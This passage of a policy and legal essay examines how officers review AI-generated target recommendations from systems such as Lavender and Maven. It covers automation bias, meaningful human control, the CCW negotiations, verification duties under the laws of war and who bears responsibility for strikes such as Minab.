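The West Point result counts against the claim that military personnel inevitably defer to AI, but it does not show how serving officers behave in a war. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and no lives depended on their answers. The researchers suspect that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public, but they do not claim to have proved it, and they surveyed the public three years before the cadets.

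The experiment's design also made deference less likely than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Lavender began with the machine's answer. Participants could also look at the aircraft, while an officer who checks only that the target is a man has no evidence about membership to weigh against the score. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate, so a system that is right nine times in ten may be harder to supervise than one that is often wrong.

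One finding supports Gould's point about accuracy rates. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Among comparable members of the public, the description of the testing had almost no effect. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which is fair if the testing was sound. If the testing was poor, the same trust leaves people vulnerable to bad advice. As Hoijtink pointed out in a radio interview, no outsider can verify the check that produced Lavender's 90% accuracy rate.

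A 12-minute survey cannot show whether working with such systems for years erodes judgement. The Australian Army Research Centre calls such erosion "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Soldiers who leave hard ethical decisions to a machine may gradually lose the ability to make them. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require following the same officers for years.

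### The official replies

The Israeli military says its rules already require the independent checks its critics demand. In its statement to The Guardian, the IDF said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the definitions in international law and in its own directives. It also said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a system.

The statement describes a rule and the officers described their practice, so both can be accurate if officers ignored the directive or commanders relaxed it for junior suspects. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts partly compatible and raised the question of whether anyone analyses and vets a target between the machine's initial screening and the team that handles the strike. Israel could answer that by publishing how often reviewers reject a recommendation, which,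 as The Ploughshares Monitor noted, outsiders do not know. If a tenth of the names are wrong and reviewers reject almost none, the review is not working.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, also said in March 2026 that "the final decision is always made by a human". Harding's *AI at war in Iran* quotes him alongside Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who feared that automation bias could turn targeting into "a mere formality". Cooper's statement does not answer that fear, because Amaral accepts that a human decides. Noah Sylvia of RUSI expected the Americans to involve people more than the Israelis had, and for longer than 20 seconds. That may well be true of most strikes, but the clearest report of deference from either war came from Bloomberg's sources, who after the Minab strike described excessive trust in Maven.

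Defenders of the software can also point out that people made deadly mistakes without it. The officers who approved the Hawija strike had no AI-generated list to rush through. Removing the software would therefore not guarantee a careful review, and neither would giving reviewers more time if they lack important information or do not think to ask for it.

### Remedies for weak review

A minimum review time is the simplest remedy but also the easiest to evade, because an officer can wait out the time without opening the file. It is also impractical when the target is a missile launcher about to move, though it can work when the target is a man asleep at home. A daily cap on targets per reviewer can also be met without careful review. The officer who did "dozens" a day might have stayed within a cap of 48 while working for only 16 minutes. The two rules are stronger together, since reviewing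 48 targets for ten minutes each would take eight hours.

Neither rule helps unless the reviewer has independent evidence to examine, meaning information that the software did not use, or at least the raw material behind its score. The West Point task suggests it would be useful for reviewers to look at this evidence and record a judgement before seeing the machine's. They would not need to understand every calculation. An Israeli colonel quoted by The Ploughshares Monitor said he could be satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he could follow the important parts of the process without knowing what each "neuron" did. Traceability would be enough for a reviewer to discover that a man's score depended on a phone he no longer owned.

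Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, recommend practical guidance and training so that users assess the output critically. The West Point results give some reason to think training could reduce deference. Training would not remove an order to accept the list, which only commanders can withdraw. An army could test whether the reviews work by planting known false entries in the queue and counting how many its officers reject.

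Klonowska told Cakmak that a state that buys AI to speed up its operations is unlikely to add procedures that slow them down, and that militaries are instead working on ways to stop users from rejecting the systems. Yet the burden need not be heavy. Kahn and colleagues report that a 20-person American unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an army assigned a tenth of the people it saved to checking evidence, it would have nearly 200 reviewers. At the pace of the first 11 days of the Iran war, about 500 strikes a day, they could spend three hours on each strike.

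## Meaningful human control and responsibility for AI-assisted strikes

Reviewers with more time would still need a standard for what their review must achieve. Since 2013, campaigners against autonomous weapons have used the standard of "meaningful human control". It requires people to have enough information, time and authority to decide on an attack themselves and answer for it.

### Attempts to define the standard

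Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted people to control each individual attack, not only the decision to deploy a weapon. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantial sense. The second premise, which applies whether or not the weapon is autonomous, resembles the complaint Gould made about Gaza eight years later.

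Article 36 continued to focus on weapons. Its *Target profiles* (2020) covers systems that use sensors to find and strike targets, and proposes rules on the conditions under which they may apply force.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) rank human control on five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
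4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can only stop it.
5. A program does everything after activation.

By default they would require level 1 or 2. Approving a name from Lavender's list is level 3. Choosing among Maven's recommendations could count as level 2, which shows a weakness in the ranking, because an officer who picks from a thousand suggestions in a few minutes would rank above one who spends a day deciding whether to approve a single name.

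In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, neither of which depends on who presses the button. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts of the situation. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

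### The standard applied to a 20-second approval

If an officer takes 20 seconds to confirm that a person on Lavender's list is a man, then approves the attack, a human is in the loop, because the attack can't happen without that approval. The American definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* is just as easy to meet. It covers weapons that engage only targets selected by a human operator. This describes the weapon, so a guided bomb meets the definition however the operator selected the target.

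Meaningful human control requires more. The officer had seen none of the intelligence behind the score. Whether the officer had enough time is harder to judge, since reportedly no rule prevented taking longer. The officer had formal authority to reject a name, but commanders had given officers permission to adopt the list. If asked to answer for the decision, the officer could explain why the army trusted the list but not why this man was on it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful control, and knowing a system's accuracy rate falls well short of that understanding.

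The approval also fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the process to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and whether a man is a civilian must be among them. Suppose one man on the list is a militant and another has inherited a militant's phone. Both pass the check, so whether a man is a civilian, the fact that matters most in law, makes no difference to the outcome. The condition is not met even if, as a defender could argue, the process responded to the reasons of the commanders, who had accepted that about one name in ten would be wrong.

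Tracing gives a different result because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. The approving officer probably understands too little about Lavender to qualify, but a commander who knew the error rate and still let officers adopt the list might. Someone more senior may therefore be responsible even when the final approval is weak.

### What the Geneva talks cover

The main international negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", measures against automation bias, training in a system's limitations and interfaces that users can understand. Gould would have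 little reason to object to any of these.

But the draft covers only weapon systems that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in, so Lavender falls outside it.

By September 2026 the draft also excluded systems where personnel determine the specific target themselves. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate argues that in such cases a human has already made the critical judgement. Gould disputes this. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September that a "specific group of targets" meant one that the personnel had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. This explanation sets no minimum for how much thought a determination requires.

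Even the Red Cross's proposals for a stricter text would not have covered Lavender, which lists people by the thousand but relies on officers to approve the attacks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Laurent Gisel, who leads the organisation's legal work on the conduct of warfare, told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that faster target creation raised concerns about human control. Gault reports that one of Gisel's red lines is AI support that removes the human from the kill chain, which a system that keeps a nominal approver would not cross.

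On 21 November 2026 the convention's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts would start developing the rules but that states had not decided whether these would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted formal negotiations. The reported mandate does not include decision-support systems. The experts' definition is open to later changes, so states could widen it, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a change.

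There are reasons to treat the two technologies separately. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant can attack at once, while a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. This difference shrinks as approval becomes a formality. Blanchard and Bruun also note that decision-support systems are used in more stages of targeting, whereas autonomous weapons operate only when an attack is carried out. They suggest that states could defensibly add decision support to the existing talks, start a separate process or take no specific approach. A separate process looks more promising than adding a second dispute to talks that took three years to agree on a definition.

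### Duties under the laws of war

Armies have legal duties that apply whatever software they use. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify binds them as customary law.

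*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing that the person or object about to be attacked is the right one. When a person has chosen a specific target in advance, as is usual with decision support, all four must be done before the weapon is launched. The 20-second check contributes a little to the last task and almost nothing to the others. The law does not require one officer to do all four, but somebody must do each of them. If the army treats Lavender's score as settling the first three, nobody has assessed whether the information about the particular man being targeted is reliable.

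In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use the reports on Gaza to argue that these systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. They reject the common view that the systems merely assist human decisions, and want regulators to address them as well as autonomous weapons. Their article supports Gould's legal case but adds little independent evidence, because it relies on many of the same reports and Dorsey belongs to her research programme.

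The strike on the school in Minab, which an outdated database entry listed as a military site, is a clearer test. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the legal researcher Natali Gbele argues that to fulfil the duty to verify, commanders must assess the reliability of any AI system that shapes the information, not just have a human make the decision. Gbele adds that journalists identified the school from public sources, which suggests that checking was feasible. Lack of time is a weak excuse, because the target was a building and the United States chose when to attack and how many targets to strike on the first day.

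Breaking this duty is not automatically a crime. Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school* (2026) that a war crime requires someone to direct an attack wilfully against civilians or to launch an indiscriminate one. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny intent or conscious acceptance of the risk. That goes too far on the published facts, because staff who trusted an old label may have sincerely believed they were attacking a base, and international courts have not settled whether recklessness is enough.

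Command responsibility does not easily fill this gap. It makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and if every subordinate made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime. State responsibility is broader. A state answers for its armed forces' violations of the laws of war, even if a victim's lawyers cannot identify a guilty officer. But the lawyers need evidence of what the army knew and checked, and the army holds most of that evidence.

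### Gould's chain of responsibility

Gould proposes tracing responsibility from the harm back through the whole chain, as the Dutch essay did, rather than relying on the final approver. The chain includes the officers, the companies and developers behind the software, and the governments that use it, and each of them can blame another.

Minab shows how easily people could shift responsibility to one another. An analyst could say that the warning was on file, and the developers could say that Maven displayed the data it received. The staff could blame the database, and their commanders could blame the staff. Each of these statements might be true, but none would excuse the other people involved, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it.

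Bo's analysis gives some legal support for including the people who set up the software in the chain of responsibility. She says that platforms of this kind let planners choose datasets and can flag old data, so failing to configure them properly could itself breach the duty to take precautions. Company staff are harder to hold responsible because they may never learn about a particular strike, and criminal law would generally reach them only if they knowingly helped with a crime.

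Gould's method identifies the people to investigate but does not establish how much blame each deserves. It would lead an investigator to both a programmer who overlooked a flaw and a general who ordered officers to ignore it. To decide how much to blame each of them, the investigator would have to find out what they knew and what they could have changed.

### The Dutch army's data centre

Gould's best-documented case of an army experimenting outside the law comes from the Netherlands and involves no killing. In *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare*, Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues (2023) studied the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, which the Dutch army created in March 2020, a week after the government announced the first COVID-19 lockdown. Officially, its staff were to gather information about the pandemic, but the army also wanted experience with data collection and predictive algorithms that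 it could later use in combat. The commander told the team to prepare for experiments because "we are reinventing ourselves".

The centre collected data on Dutch citizens without a legal basis and shared assessments with the police and the national counter-terrorism coordinator. Gould's research programme, IRW, reports that the work continued despite warnings from the ministry's military lawyers. The work stopped after eight months, when the newspaper NRC exposed it and the defence minister intervened.

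A freedom of information request then produced more than 400 emails, minutes and orders. From about 1,600 pages of this material, Gould and colleagues identified three habits that had kept the project going. Officers acted like entrepreneurs, relied on informal networks outside the hierarchy, and described their work as an experiment. Gould and colleagues predict that such habits will spread responsibility more thinly and weaken democratic accountability in algorithmic warfare.

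The documents are much stronger evidence than anonymous testimony. The study appeared four days before the Hamas attack of October 2023, so Gould's concern about responsibility did not begin with Gaza. But the centre analysed public sentiment and disinformation, so its history cannot show how officers approve air strikes. The case is useful mainly as evidence about legal safeguards. Lawyers pointed to an existing rule, but nobody enforced it until outsiders found out. Outsiders are less likely to find out during a war, when most of the relevant documents are secret.

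### The case against new rules

Russia holds that existing law is enough. Its delegate accepts that human control matters but says that states should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting. Turkey joined the consensus on the experts' report but insisted that the report's references to human control created no new legal standard. Both were speaking about autonomous weapons, but the argument for relying on existing law is at least as strong for decision support. The duty to verify already forbids an army from bombing someone whom nobody has properly checked, and an army that ignores this duty might ignore a new one too.

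The Dutch case supports part of this argument, because the existing rules were enough once the facts became public. It also shows that new rules are not necessarily stricter. A commission that examined the centre's legal basis suggested a new framework for "hybrid" threats, and Gould and colleagues complain that nobody questioned the underlying demand for more algorithms. But "everything feasible" is a vague standard when only the army knows what was feasible. A duty to keep records and disclose them to an independent investigator would make the existing law easier to enforce without changing whom an army may attack.

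Others argue that restrictions could lead to civilian deaths. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use decision-support systems to map critical infrastructure and improve estimates of civilian harm. The functions Bo describes could have prompted someone to check newer images of the school in Minab. Discouraging armies from using the software at all would sacrifice these benefits, so it makes more sense to regulate how they rely on it.

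The military objection is that an army that studies each target for an hour could lose to an otherwise equal opponent that needs a minute, especially when the targets are mobile missile launchers. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western armies cannot combine targeting at machine speed with their present form of oversight. He wants them to redesign oversight rather than abandon it, and to agree in advance which judgements must remain human. In British practice, for example, a legal adviser considers whether the army could lawfully strike a target, but a policy adviser also considers whether it should, and software that speeds up the legal assessment does not settle that political question.

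The objection that strict review would slow armies down is serious for a war between equals, but it hardly applies to Lavender's targets. Israel was not racing an equal opponent when it bombed junior suspects in their homes. Strict review of strikes on homes and other fixed sites would give up little of the speed that armies say they need.

### What Gould proposes

Gould wants public debate and research to cover the whole chain and to stop treating a human in the loop as sufficient protection. Neither the 2024 article in The Conversation nor the 2025 interview with Utrecht University proposes a specific rule, such as a minimum review time or maximum error rate, or settles how courts should divide liability between an officer, a commander and a software company.

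An army could record, for every strike, how old the data were, who set the threshold, what evidence the reviewer opened and who authorised any shortcut. Such a record would let investigators apply Gould's method to a particular strike, provided that someone outside the army could read it. Bo notes that tools for logging decisions and keeping audit trails already exist.
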